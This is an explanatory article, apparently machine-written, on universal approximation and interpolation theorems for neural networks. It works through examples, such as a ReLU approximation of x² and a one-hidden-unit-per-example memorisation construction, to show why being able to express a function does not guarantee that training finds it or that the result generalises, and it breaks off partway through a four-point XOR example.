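# Universal approximation and interpolation in neural networks, and what they do not imply about generalisation

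## Training error, test error and what an existence theorem says

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. To train one to recognise handwriting or forecast demand, people collect example inputs with their correct outputs, and a computer adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the correct ones. Since the late 1980s, mathematicians have proved two families of theorems about these networks. Universal approximation theorems show that, for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region, some network approximates it as closely as one likes. Interpolation theorems show that, for any finite data set, some network of modest size fits it exactly. Both are existence theorems, which prove that suitable weights exist but do not show how to find them from data.

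A network can predict well only if its architecture can compute something close to the right function. Expressivity (the set of functions an architecture can compute as its weights vary) is therefore necessary for good prediction, but it is far from sufficient, because training may miss the good weights, and weights that fit the examples may still do badly on new cases. So these theorems alone are not a good reason to expect neural networks to learn well, though people often cite them as one.

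### Networks and gradient descent

A feedforward network passes its input through a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants called biases (which also count as weights here) and applies a fixed nonlinear function. This function is usually the ReLU, max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The nonlinearity is essential because two layers without it compute W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which multiplies out to a single linear layer. Depth is the number of layers with weights, and width is the number of units in the widest hidden layer (a layer before the output).

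Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of their textbook *Deep Learning*, work through a very small example. The XOR function takes two binary inputs and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The best linear model outputs 0.5 on all four possible inputs, which is useless. A network of depth two and width two gets every case right:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) − 2 · max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0)

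It returns 0 on (0, 0), 1 on (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 2 − 2 = 0 on (1, 1).

The textbook's weights were written down by hand, which nobody can do for a network with billions of them. Practitioners use gradient descent instead. They start from small random weights, compute how the error changes with each weight, and move every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Take a single weight w with error (w − 3)², starting at w = 0. The slope there is −6, so a step size of 0.1 moves w to 0.6. The next step moves it to 1.08, and w gradually approaches 3. This error curve has only one minimum, but a network's error surface is usually more complicated. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that gradient descent on such a surface is not guaranteed to reach the lowest point and depends on where it starts.

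### Error on the sample and error on new cases

Training error is the average error on the examples used for fitting. Test error is the expected error on a fresh example from the same source. If a spam filter misfiles 2 of the 1,000 messages it was fitted to and would misfile 1 in 20 new ones, its training error is 0.2% and its test error is 5%. The difference, 4.8 percentage points, is the generalisation gap. We can't compute test error exactly because the source is unknown, but we can estimate it using examples held back from training.

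Regularisation is any measure taken to limit how closely a model fits the training data. A common form adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training error, where the user chooses λ. Suppose the model is y = wx and the only example is x = 1, y = 1. Minimising (w − 1)² + λw² gives w = 1/(1 + λ), so λ = 0.25 reduces the weight from 1 to 0.8 and leaves a small error on the example.

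VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures the flexibility of a class of yes-or-no rules. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible labelling. Rules of the form "yes if x ≥ t" have VC dimension 1 because they can label any one point either way, but no choice of t gives yes at the smaller of two points and no at the larger. Straight-line boundaries in the plane have VC dimension 3, and they cannot produce the XOR labelling of four points.

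The VC dimension determines how much data a worst-case guarantee requires. Zhimin Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, restates the classical result for the case where the class contains the true rule. If the class has VC dimension d, the number of examples needed to bring test error below ε with probability 1 − δ grows in proportion to (d + log(1/δ))/ε, whatever the source of the data. If the VC dimension is infinite, no number of examples is enough for every source.

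Sutherland (2025) proves in the lecture notes *Universal Approximation* that any universal class has infinite VC dimension when its outputs are thresholded at zero to give yes-or-no labels. For any finite set of points and any labelling of them, some continuous function is clearly positive at the yes points and clearly negative at the no points, and a universal class contains a function close enough to have the same signs. Universality is therefore enough to rule out the generalisation guarantee that relies on finite VC dimension.

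This result is less damning than it sounds, because it concerns networks of all sizes taken together, whereas a ReLU architecture of fixed size has finite VC dimension. The guarantee is also a worst case over every possible data distribution. Even when VC dimension is finite, it misses other influences on generalisation. *Deep learning theory lecture notes* (Telgarsky, 2021) cites a 1996 result by Peter Bartlett in which generalisation varies with the size of the weights while the architecture and its VC dimension stay fixed.

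### Where test error comes from

Write f for the network that training returns and h for some good reference network in the same class, for instance the one with the lowest test error. Telgarsky splits the test error of f as follows:

Test(f) = [Test(f) − Train(f)] + [Train(f) − Train(h)] + [Train(h) − Test(h)] + Test(h)

The equation holds trivially, since everything on the right except Test(f) cancels. Its use is in keeping different failures apart.

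- **Approximation** is Test(h): how well the best network in the class would predict if someone handed over its weights.
- **Optimisation** is Train(f) − Train(h): how far training falls short of the reference network on the examples.
- **Generalisation** is the sum of the two remaining brackets: how far performance on the sample misleads about performance at large, for f and for h.

Suppose the best network in the class has a training error of 3.5% and a test error of 4%, while the trained network has a training error of 1% and a test error of 9%. The terms are then 8, −2.5, −0.5 and 4 percentage points, which add up to the trained network's test error of 9%. Optimisation has gone better than it needed to, since the trained network fits the training examples more closely than the best network does. Nearly all of the error comes from the first term, the gap between the trained network's test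 and training errors.

An approximation theorem applies only to the last term. If changing a prediction by one unit changes the loss by at most ρ, then a network that stays within ε of a target function everywhere has a test error within ρε of the target's. A large enough network can therefore achieve a Test(h) close to that of the best continuous function. That error need not be zero, because when the source contains label noise, meaning labels that differ from what the true rule would give, even the true rule gets those labels wrong.

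The same term shows why expressivity is necessary. If the four XOR inputs are equally likely, the best linear model has a mean squared error of 0.25, and more data or computing time will not lower it. But for prediction, the class only has to come close to one target on the inputs that occur, which is a weaker requirement than universality.

In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet (2007) measure the optimisation term by how much an unfinished training run raises expected error on new cases, whereas Telgarsky measures it on the training set. The difference matters when a run stops early, because its training error may be well above the minimum while its error on new cases is no worse. Bottou and Bousquet conclude that, in practice, there is little point in minimising training error to many decimal places, since it only approximates test error.

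For models that are linear in d weights, they bound the sum of the estimation and optimisation errors by a constant times ρ + √(d/n), where n is the number of examples and ρ (here a different quantity from the one above) is how far from the minimum training stopped. Quadrupling n with d fixed halves the second term. Once d exceeds n, √(d/n) exceeds one and the bound no longer guarantees a small error. Such a model may still predict well, because this is only an upper bound, and they call its rate pessimistic in many important cases.

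### The order of the quantifiers

In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhilin Zhao (2026) describes a useful trained network as the result of three events together: the class contains a good predictor, training finds competitive weights, and the selected function also works on unseen data. Each event corresponds to a claim with its own "for every" and "there exists".

| Claim | Spelled out |
|---|---|
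| Existence: for every target there are weights | For every continuous target g and tolerance ε, there exist a network size and weights such that, for every input in the region, the output is within ε of g |
| Training: the procedure reaches such weights | For a given architecture, data set and procedure, for most random starts, there exists an affordable number of steps after which training error is below ε |
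| Prediction: the weights reached predict well | For a given procedure and source of data, there exists an affordable sample size such that, for most samples of that size, the trained network's test error is below ε |

In the existence claim, we choose the weights after the target g, so we can inspect g at every point and tailor the network to it. In training and prediction, we have to fix the procedure before we know the target, and it has to work from a finite list of examples. Zhimin Zhao makes the same contrast in symbols. Expressibility has the form "there is a function that is right on every input", while learnability begins "there is an algorithm such that, for every target and every distribution of data...".

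His example is the AES cipher. A short program can compute it given the key, so a compact, correct rule exists. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn that rule from pairs of plain and encrypted text.

Training does not have to find the particular weights a proof constructs, because other weights may work equally well. *Deep Feedforward Networks* makes this point about XOR, which has many equivalent solutions besides the one above. *Differentiable Horn Programs* (2026) constructs weights that reproduce a set of if-then rules and reports that gradient descent on synthetic rules ended far from those weights. Distance alone is weak evidence that training failed. Whether it failed depends on the error at the weights where it stopped.

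### A polynomial through every point

Polynomials separate the claims without any neural machinery. Take n points (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) with distinct inputs. Some polynomial of degree at most n − 1 passes through all of them, and Lagrange's formula gives it outright:

p(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ · Πⱼ≠ᵢ (x − xⱼ)/(xᵢ − xⱼ)

At x = xᵢ the i-th product equals 1 and all the others equal 0, so p(xᵢ) = yᵢ. The labels can be anything, including the results of coin tosses. This existence theorem is constructive, since the formula gives a polynomial with zero training error for any choice of labels.

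Now suppose the true rule is y = x and the inputs are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, but the example at x = 2 is wrongly labelled 3. The polynomial through all six points has zero training error, but it predicts −9 at x = 6, where the right answer is 6. It is also wrong within the range of the data, predicting about −0.32 at x = 0.5. An ordinary least-squares line does not fit the wrong label and has a mean squared training error of about 0.14, but its prediction at x = 6 is much more accurate, at about 6.07.

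Label noise is not even needed. With the correct labels, the polynomial of degree at most five is exactly y = x, and all is well. Allow degree six, so that there are seven coefficients for six examples, and every function of the form

x + c · x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)(x − 5)

fits perfectly, whatever the value of c. At x = 6 it predicts 6 + 720c, which can be any number at all. The data cannot choose between these functions. Something else has to, whether a penalty, the habits of the fitting procedure or a person's prior belief about the rule.

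The same example shows that a solution can exist and still be slow to reach by training. Lagrange's formula gives the degree-five polynomial directly. For gradient descent on its six coefficients, the error surface is at least 1.8 million times more sharply curved in some directions than in others, because the average of x¹⁰ over the six inputs is about 1.8 million while the average of the constant feature is 1. According to Bottou and Bousquet, the number of steps needed to reach accuracy ρ is on the order of this ratio times log(1/ρ), which means millions of steps for a six-point data set. Rescaling the inputs would help a good deal. Whether training reaches the weights therefore depends on the procedure and the coordinates as well as on the class of functions.

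The polynomial's error surface has a single valley. In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) studied training on error surfaces without this property. They used a small "teacher" network to label the data and trained "student" networks of the same size or larger on those labels, which guaranteed that weights with zero error existed. They then counted how many students reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁸. With two-dimensional inputs, the success rate fell as the teacher grew from 2 to 16 hidden units, and it was usually lowest for teachers whose units all pointed in similar directions. Their analysis of a two-unit case shows that training can fail when both student units copy the same teacher unit and leave the other unmatched. The loss threshold is strict, and students with far more units than their teacher may do better, but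 the experiment shows that the existence of zero-error weights does not guarantee that training will find them.

Mathematicians who prove that a network exists tend to be careful not to claim that training will find it. *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (2026), which concerns the shapes a network's output can take, includes a warning that its theorem does not show gradient descent can consistently reach the network. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that ReLU networks can represent some functions that gradient descent cannot learn in any polynomial number of steps.

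Polynomials are also universal approximators, as Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885, and so are decision trees. Sutherland remarks that people seldom say decision trees can do anything, though this is as true of trees as of neural networks. If neural networks predict better than polynomials or trees on some task, universality cannot be the reason, since all three have it.

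## How to build a network that approximates a given function

### One input: drawing a curve with ReLU units

A network with one input and a single hidden ReLU layer can produce any connected curve made of finitely many straight pieces, and a person can work out its weights by hand. The unit max(x − t, 0) outputs zero until x reaches t and then rises with slope 1. If the output layer multiplies it by a, this unit changes the slope of the network's output by a at t and nowhere else. The network produces a given curve if it has one unit at the start and one at every corner, with each output weight equal to the change of slope at that point.

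Take g(x) = x² between 0 and 1 and cut the interval into N equal pieces. The straight line that joins the ends of the curve on the j-th piece has slope (2j − 1)/N. The first slope is therefore 1/N, and each later one is steeper by 2/N, which gives the network

f(x) = (1/N) · max(x, 0) + (2/N) · [max(x − 1/N, 0) + max(x − 2/N, 0) + … + max(x − (N − 1)/N, 0)]

With N = 2 this is 0.5 · max(x, 0) + max(x − 0.5, 0), which matches x² at x = 0, 0.5 and 1, with values 0, 0.25 and 1. On a piece from p to p + 1/N, the network's output exceeds x² by (x − p)(p + 1/N − x), which peaks at 1/(4N²) in the middle. Ten pieces, and so ten units, approximate x² to within 0.0025 everywhere on the interval. Fifty reduce the maximum error to 0.0001.

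The recipe works for any continuous g on a closed, bounded interval. For every tolerance ε, there is a distance δ such that inputs closer than δ have outputs within ε of each other. If every piece is shorter than δ, then for any x in a piece, the values of g at the two ends are within ε of g(x). The network's output at x lies between those two values, so it is also within ε of g(x). This proves universal approximation for one input, and anyone who can look up g at the corners can compute the weights.

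Sutherland gives a version with threshold units, which output 0 or 1, so the network's output is a staircase. If g is M-Lipschitz, meaning that its outputs never differ by more than M times the distance between the inputs, M/ε steps are enough for an error of ε. For x² on this interval, M is 2, so an error of 0.0025 takes 800 equal steps. Ten ReLU units achieve the same error, so the number of units needed depends a great deal on how well they suit the target. Placing a step only where the curve has risen by another 0.0025 would cut the 800 steps to 400.

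### Many inputs: the theorems of 1989 and 1993

With several inputs, a hidden unit computes σ(w·x + b), where w·x is a weighted sum of the inputs and σ is the layer's fixed nonlinear activation function. The unit's output is constant in every direction perpendicular to w, which makes it hard to adjust the network's function in one region without changing it elsewhere. Hutter points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory* that, with two or more inputs, a network with one hidden layer cannot compute a function that is zero outside a bounded region unless that function is zero everywhere.

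A second hidden layer solves this problem. In the plane, four threshold units can test whether a point lies to the right of a box's left side, to the left of its right side, above its bottom and below its top. A fifth unit in the next layer switches on only when all four do, so it detects points inside the box. If small boxes tile the region and the output layer weights each box's unit by the value of g there, the network approximates g.

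One hidden layer turns out to be enough all the same, because the network only has to be right inside a bounded region. Three papers proved this in 1989, by George Cybenko, by Ken-ichi Funahashi, and by Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, set out the results side by side. Cybenko's theorem concerns continuous sigmoidal activation functions, which tend to 0 for very negative inputs and to 1 for very positive ones. For every continuous g on the cube [0, 1]ᵈ and every ε > 0, there exist a number N and weights such that

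|g(x) − Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)| < ε for every x in the cube, with j running from 1 to N.

Hornik and his co-authors proved the same result for increasing sigmoidal functions in a different way, which Hutter outlines. The product of two sums of cosines is also a sum of cosines, because cos a · cos b = ½ cos(a + b) + ½ cos(a − b). The Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which generalises Weierstrass's result about polynomials, then implies that sums of cosines can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function on the cube. Each cosine depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs, so a smoothed staircase of sigmoidal units can approximate it.

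Moshe Leshno and colleagues proved in 1993 that a continuous activation function makes networks with one hidden layer universal exactly when it is not a polynomial. It is easy to see why polynomials fail. If the activation function is a polynomial of degree 3, every such network, however wide, computes a polynomial of degree at most 3, which cannot follow a curve with ten peaks.

For the other half, Hutter sketches an argument for smooth activation functions that uses small differences between units. Take softplus, σ(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ), a smooth relative of the ReLU, and a small number h. Then

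x² ≈ (4/h²) · [σ(hx) + σ(−hx) − 2σ(0)]

with an error of about h²x⁴/24. At h = 0.1, these two units approximate x² on [0, 1] to within 0.0005, which beats ten ReLU units, and a smaller h improves the accuracy without any extra units. Higher-order differences give x³, x⁴ and so on, hence every polynomial, and Weierstrass's theorem does the rest. The price appears in the weights. The output weights are 400 at h = 0.1 and 40,000 at h = 0.01, and they multiply a difference between nearly equal numbers, so any rounding error grows with them.

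Polynomial activations prevent universal approximation only in shallow networks. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues, 2026) proves that when depth is unrestricted, a broad family of architectures is universal exactly when it contains some operation that is not affine (a linear function plus a constant). The family includes the attention and normalisation layers of transformers, the architecture behind current language models. With the activation z², for example, layers can multiply because xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²]/4, and stacking them repeats the multiplication to yield polynomials of any degree.

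### Why Cybenko's proof supplies no weights

Cybenko argued by contradiction. He assumed that some continuous function on the cube is at least a fixed distance from every network with one hidden layer.

1. The Hahn–Banach theorem then provides a linear rule L that turns each continuous function into a number, gives 0 for every network, and gives something other than 0 for at least one continuous function.
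2. By the Riesz representation theorem, L amounts to integrating the function against a signed measure, which one can picture as a fixed spread of positive and negative charge over the cube. For every choice of w and b, the charge-weighted total of σ(w·x + b) is therefore zero.
3. Now multiply w and b by an ever larger number. The unit steepens into a step that equals 1 on one side of a flat cut and 0 on the other. So the total charge on either side of every flat cut is zero. (Shifting the biases slightly deals with charge that sits exactly on the cut.)
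4. Steps stacked along one direction approximate the waves cos(w·x) and sin(w·x), so the charge-weighted total of every wave is zero as well. Only a spread with no charge anywhere has this property. L then gives 0 for every function, which contradicts step 1.

These steps rule out an obstacle to approximation without using the target's values or choosing N or any weights, whether for x² or another function. For this reason, Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, call the proof nonconstructive. Similarly, in plane geometry, one can prove that combinations of two arrows reach every point of the plane by checking that no third arrow is perpendicular to both, but this check does not show how much of each arrow is needed to reach a given point. Solving two equations would give those amounts, whereas in Cybenko's setting even the number of unknowns to solve for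 is not known.

### The conditions

The theorem requires a closed, bounded region, a continuous target and unlimited width.

The ten-piece network for x² shows why the region has to be bounded. Beyond x = 1, its output continues along the last straight piece, with slope 1.9, so at x = 10 it gives 18.1 instead of 100. Every ReLU network of finite size eventually becomes linear along any ray, so none can approximate x² over the whole number line. The theorem also does not constrain a network's output outside the region, even just past the edge.

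The target's continuity matters less in practice. If the target jumps from 0 to 1, a continuous network must be wrong by at least a half somewhere near the jump. But Sutherland notes that a network that replaces the jump with a steep ramp is wrong only in a narrow strip, and the probability that an input falls in the strip shrinks to zero as the strip narrows. The error on new cases can therefore be made as small as we like, even though the largest error remains at least a half.

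The width N may depend on both the target and ε, and no fixed N works for every target. Unlimited depth can replace unlimited width. Mukherjee and Talukdar report that ReLU networks with d inputs and one output are universal with only d + 1 units per layer if the number of layers is unlimited, but that d units per layer are too few.

### The cost of serving every target

None of this limits how large N may be. Suppose that g has d inputs between 0 and 1, and that moving every input by at most ε changes g by at most ε. A function that is constant on each box of side ε can then approximate g to within ε, and it takes (1/ε)ᵈ boxes to fill the input cube. An error of 0.1 requires 10 boxes with one input, 100 with two and 10¹⁰ with ten. The two-layer construction uses at least one unit for each box. Richard Bellman called this kind of growth the curse of dimensionality. Sutherland adds that the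 ReLU version of the construction also needs very large weights to make the sides of the boxes steep, and controls only the average error.

Even a cleverer design needs on the order of (1/ε)ᵈ weights to reach error ε for every such g, according to a theorem that assumes the weights vary continuously with the target. Hutter gives the intuition that the target can rise or dip a little in each box independently of the others, so describing it takes about one number per box. Smoother targets need fewer weights. If g has m bounded derivatives, the exponent falls from d to d/m.

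Hutter describes a smooth activation function σ whose graph contains, one after another, a copy of every polynomial with rational coefficients. A single unit σ(x + m), with the right whole number m, then approximates any continuous function on [0, 1], so counting units is informative only when the activation function is an ordinary one. The assumption of continuity excludes this construction, because m is an index into an infinite list of polynomials and a slight change in the target can require a very different m. Such jumps would also make the construction useless for gradient descent.

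Very deep networks of ordinary ReLU units can improve on the (1/ε)ᵈ rate, but their size still grows exponentially with d. Mukherjee and Talukdar quote a 2021 theorem by Michael Kohler and Sophie Langer that, for Lipschitz targets, gives networks of fixed width with on the order of (1/ε)^(d/2) layers. At d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this factor is 10⁵ instead of 10¹⁰. But for ten inputs the theorem also requires a width of about 300 billion units, so the saving would appear only at far smaller errors. Bandeira and colleagues state that exponential dependence on d is unavoidable for the classical smoothness classes.

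### Barron's bound

The way out is to ask for less than every continuous function. In 1993 Andrew Barron identified a class of targets for which the rate does not get worse as inputs are added. Write g as a mixture of waves, g(x) = ∫ e^(iw·x) ĝ(w) dw, where |ĝ(w)| is the strength of the wave with frequency w. The Barron norm adds up these strengths, counting fast waves more heavily:

‖g‖ = ∫ |w| · |ĝ(w)| dw

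If the norm ‖g‖ is finite, then for any distribution of inputs on a ball of radius r and every N, some network with one hidden layer of N + 1 sigmoidal units has a mean squared error of at most 4r²‖g‖²/N. With r = 1 and a norm of 5, the bound is 100/N. For N = 10,000, the mean squared error is therefore at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, whether the function has ten inputs or a thousand.

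The reason is similar to why an opinion poll's accuracy depends on how many people are asked and hardly at all on the size of the country. Apart from a constant, a function with finite norm is an average of scaled sigmoidal units, possibly infinitely many of them. If N units are drawn at random from this collection and averaged, the expected squared error falls in proportion to 1/N in any dimension. At least one set of N units must therefore have an error no larger than this expected value. This is another existence argument, since drawing the units requires knowing g. Yuly Makovoz later sharpened the rate to N^−(1 + 1/d), with a matching lower bound, so 1/N is close to the best possible rate when d is large.

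The norm itself can grow quickly with the dimension d. For the bell-shaped function exp(−|x|²/2) it grows only about as fast as √d, which is harmless, but for products it can grow much faster. For example, the wave 1.06 sin t + 0.35 sin 3t peaks at 1, although its two strengths add up to 1.41. If we multiply d such waves together, one for each input, the product still peaks at 1, but its strengths add up to 1.41ᵈ, which is about 32 for ten inputs and about a billion for sixty. The norm grows with this sum, and the bound squares the norm. The forum post *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* identifies this exponential growth as the weakness of a result that looks very strong. Applying the bound to a given task therefore requires an estimate of the norm.

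### What depth adds

One hidden layer already suffices for universality, so further layers cannot add to what networks can approximate in principle. They can, however, reduce the number of units enormously for some targets. The standard example is the tent map, which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second half. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, writes it as

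m(x) = max(2 · max(x, 0) − 4 · max(x − ½, 0), 0)

For x between 0 and 1, the outer maximum has no effect, so two hidden units and a weighted sum are enough. The outputs also lie between 0 and 1, so, as Zhilin Zhao points out, they can be used as inputs to another copy of the same module.

When the tent function is composed with itself, the inner tent rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, so the outer tent traces its peak twice. Each further copy doubles the number of peaks, so k copies produce a curve with 2ᵏ⁻¹ peaks and 2ᵏ straight pieces. Twenty copies use 40 units and produce 1,048,576 pieces. In a network with a single hidden layer, each unit adds at most one corner, so the same curve needs at least 1,048,575 units.

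Telgarsky's earlier paper, *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015), traces the gap to the difference between adding curves, which extra units in a layer do, and composing them, which extra layers do. If one curve has k pieces and another has l, their sum has at most about k + l pieces, but their composition can have k times l.

The shallow network cannot approximate the twenty-fold tent well either. With 1,000 units, its output has at most 1,001 straight pieces, so it crosses the height ½ at most 1,001 times, while the tent crosses it more than a million times. Between its own crossings, the shallow curve stays on one side of ½ while the tent repeatedly changes sides. A counting lemma by Telgarsky implies that the shallow curve is on the opposite side of ½ from the tent throughout at least 49.9% of the intervals between the tent's crossings, which is hardly better than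 a constant function.

The theorem in *Benefits of depth* also covers shallower networks with more than one hidden layer. For every k, there is a function that a ReLU network computes with 3k³ + 12 units in 2k³ + 8 layers, but that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units approximates with an average error below 1/64. At k = 20, the deep network has 24,012 units, while a network with at most 20 layers needs more than a million to get below that error. For k of 12 or less, 2ᵏ is smaller than the number of units in the deep network, so the theorem does not show that depth saves units.

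Bandeira and colleagues mention a more natural example than sawtooth curves, the product x₁x₂⋯x_d. A shallow network needs a number of units exponential in d to approximate it. A deep network can multiply the inputs in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on, which takes d − 1 multiplications and a number of units proportional to d.

*The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (Berzal, 2026) concludes from results of this kind that depth is fundamentally more powerful than width. This is true when networks are compared by their number of units. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) shows that the advantage for the sawtooth disappears when they are compared by the size of their weights, because the weight norm needed to represent the curve grows exponentially with the number of compositions at any depth. The norm has to grow because the tent composed with itself twenty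 times has slopes of about a million. If the tent is scaled down to half its height or less, composing it with itself produces no new peaks, only a lower tent. So a deep network can produce the million pieces with few units but not with small weights, which matters wherever regularisation penalises large weights.

*Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* acknowledges that each depth result is too specific to reveal much about realistic tasks, but finds that the target functions share a structure in which each step uses the result of the one before. This is a plausible reason to expect depth to help with real tasks that have the same structure, but it doesn't prove that real tasks have it.

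### Network size and the best algorithm

Kratsios and colleagues turn this pattern into a theorem. They object that the classical theory measures difficulty by smoothness alone. By that measure, √x is as rough as a typical path of Brownian motion (the jagged track of a randomly jostled particle), so the classical bound for both is on the order of 1/ε² units to reach an error of ε, even though only √x can be computed by a short procedure. Their own bound for √x is on the order of 1/ε. At an error of 0.01, that is about 100 units instead of 10,000, ignoring constants.

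The theorem starts from a circuit, meaning a fixed arrangement of elementary operations such as addition, multiplication, maximum and roots. If a circuit computes g to within ε, then some network computes g to within 2ε, and its depth, width and number of weights are bounded in terms of the circuit's. The proof replaces each operation with a small block of units and connects the blocks in the same way as the operations. For x², the network's size does not grow as ε shrinks, just as the two softplus units above reach any accuracy by adjusting h alone.

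Shortest paths show how large the difference can be. For ten towns, the inputs are the 45 direct distances between pairs, and the outputs are the shortest distances by any route. The grid construction would need about 10⁴⁵ boxes at an error of 0.1. But the Floyd–Warshall algorithm goes through the towns one at a time and checks, for each pair, whether a detour through that town is shorter. This check takes the smaller of two numbers, which a ReLU unit can do exactly, since min(a, b) = a − max(a − b, 0). Each round needs 45 units for the corrections and 45 to carry the current distances forward, so a network can compute the exact answer in ten rounds with 900 units.

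Sutherland cites an older result of the same form for binary inputs. A network with one hidden layer of threshold units can represent every function of d binary inputs, but in general the layer's width must be exponential in d. However, if a program computes the function in at most T steps, a network of size on the order of T² can also compute it.

Kratsios and colleagues note several limits of their 2026 bounds. The bounds count layers, units and nonzero weights, but not weight precision, memory or training time. For circuits that use the maximum operation, the general bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the circuit's depth, so when there are many towns, the hand-built shortest-path network is much smaller than the one the theorem would give. The theorem applies when someone can exhibit a good circuit, or at least show that one exists.

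Polynomials and decision trees are universal too, but how large a model must be depends on both the model class and the target function. A polynomial represents x² exactly with one term, while a ReLU network needs more pieces to approximate it more accurately. A deep network is more compact for Telgarsky's sawtooth function, which it computes with 3k³ + 12 units. His theorem also covers sums of decision trees, which need about 2^(k³) nodes in total to approximate the same function. Kratsios and colleagues advise users to treat approximation power as a baseline that nearly all architectures share, and to compare architectures on other grounds, such as how well they train and which functions they tend to learn.

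## How to build a network that fits any finite data set

Fitting a finite data set is easier than approximating a continuous function, because the network only has to be correct on the given inputs and can do anything elsewhere. Universal approximation already guarantees a network with training error arbitrarily close to zero. Direct constructions fit the data exactly, with much smaller networks.

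### From approximation to low training error

Suppose that the inputs x₁, …, xₙ are all different, and let δ be the smallest distance between any two of them. Put a cone over each input, with the label yᵢ as its height and δ/2 as the radius of its base:

g(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ · max(1 − 2|x − xᵢ|/δ, 0)

The i-th cone has height yᵢ at xᵢ and all the others are zero there, so g(xᵢ) = yᵢ. Since g is continuous, some network stays within ε of it on a closed, bounded region that contains the data. The network's mean squared training error is then below ε². If the labels are 1 and −1 and ε is less than 1, every output also has the right sign, as in Sutherland's argument about VC dimension.

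The labels can be anything, as with Lagrange's polynomial, because they only set the heights of the cones. Outside the cones, g is zero, which is rarely a good prediction.

The argument fails when the same input occurs with different labels. If one image appears twice, once labelled 0 and once labelled 1, a function minimises its mean squared error on the pair by outputting 0.5, which still leaves an error of 0.25. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) therefore assume distinct inputs in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*. They leave out the inconsistently labelled images when they apply their theorem to ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs.

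Such conflicts are normal in language. *Next-token prediction capacity* (Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis, 2024) gives the example of "I like", which may precede "dogs" or "cats". Language models train on cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the word that came next. If "dogs" follows three times out of four and "cats" follows once, the best model assigns them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and its loss is 0.56. This minimum is the entropy of the data, and no network, however large, can go below it.

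Even when the labels are consistent, a network that can classify every example correctly may have no weights that minimise the cross-entropy loss. A yes-or-no classifier usually turns its output s into a probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) for "yes". An output of 1 on a "yes" example gives a loss of 0.31. Multiplying the output weights by ten gives an output of 10 and a loss of 0.000045. The loss keeps falling as the weights grow, but it never reaches zero at finite weights.

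The cone argument is also a poor guide to how large a network must be. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark for image classifiers, has 50,000 training images, and a common version describes each by 2,352 numbers. A network with 50,000 hidden units is enough to fit them, whereas the box construction of the previous section, even with only two boxes along each dimension, would need 2²³⁵² boxes, a number with more than 700 digits.

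### One hidden unit per example

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, prove this as their Theorem 1. For any n distinct inputs z₁, …, zₙ with d coordinates each, and any real labels, a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights fits every example exactly. The network has the form

c(z) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max(a·z − bⱼ, 0), with j running from 1 to n.

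The proof chooses the weights in three steps.

1. **Project the inputs to a line.** Pick a direction a for which the numbers xᵢ = a·zᵢ are all different. A direction fails only if it is perpendicular to the difference between two inputs. There are finitely many pairs of inputs, so almost every direction works. Number the examples so that x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ.
2. **Interleave the biases.** Choose b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ < … < bₙ < xₙ. The j-th unit then outputs zero on the first j − 1 examples and a positive number on the j-th example and all later ones.
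3. **Solve for the output weights.** The equation for the first example contains only w₁, the equation for the second contains only w₁ and w₂, and so on. Mathematicians call such a system triangular, and one can solve it from the top down. The i-th equation multiplies the new unknown wᵢ by xᵢ − bᵢ, which is positive, so there is always a solution.

The 2n + d parameters are the d numbers in a, n biases and n output weights. The total is this small only if all the hidden units share one copy of a. An ordinary network stores a separate copy for each unit, so Yun and colleagues count (d + 2)n parameters for the same construction. For CIFAR-10, the two counts are 102,352 and 117.7 million.

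Zhang and colleagues also show how to make the network narrower by making it deeper. They cut the line into intervals, assign a layer to the examples in each interval, and add a few units that select the right layer's output. A network of depth k needs a width of only n/k, up to a constant factor, and the total number of weights stays proportional to n + d.

### Four points by hand

The XOR inputs from the first section can serve as an example. The dot products of (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) with a = (1, 2) are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Adding 1 to each, which can be done by adjusting the biases, gives the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4. The label is −1 where XOR is true and 1 where it is false, so the labels are 1, −1, −1 and 1.

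Put each bias 0.5 below its input, at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. The equations are

- 0.5w₁ = 1, so w₁ = 2
- 1.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ = −1, so w₂ = −8
- 2.5w₁ + 1.5w₂ + 0.5w₃ = −1, so w₃ = 12
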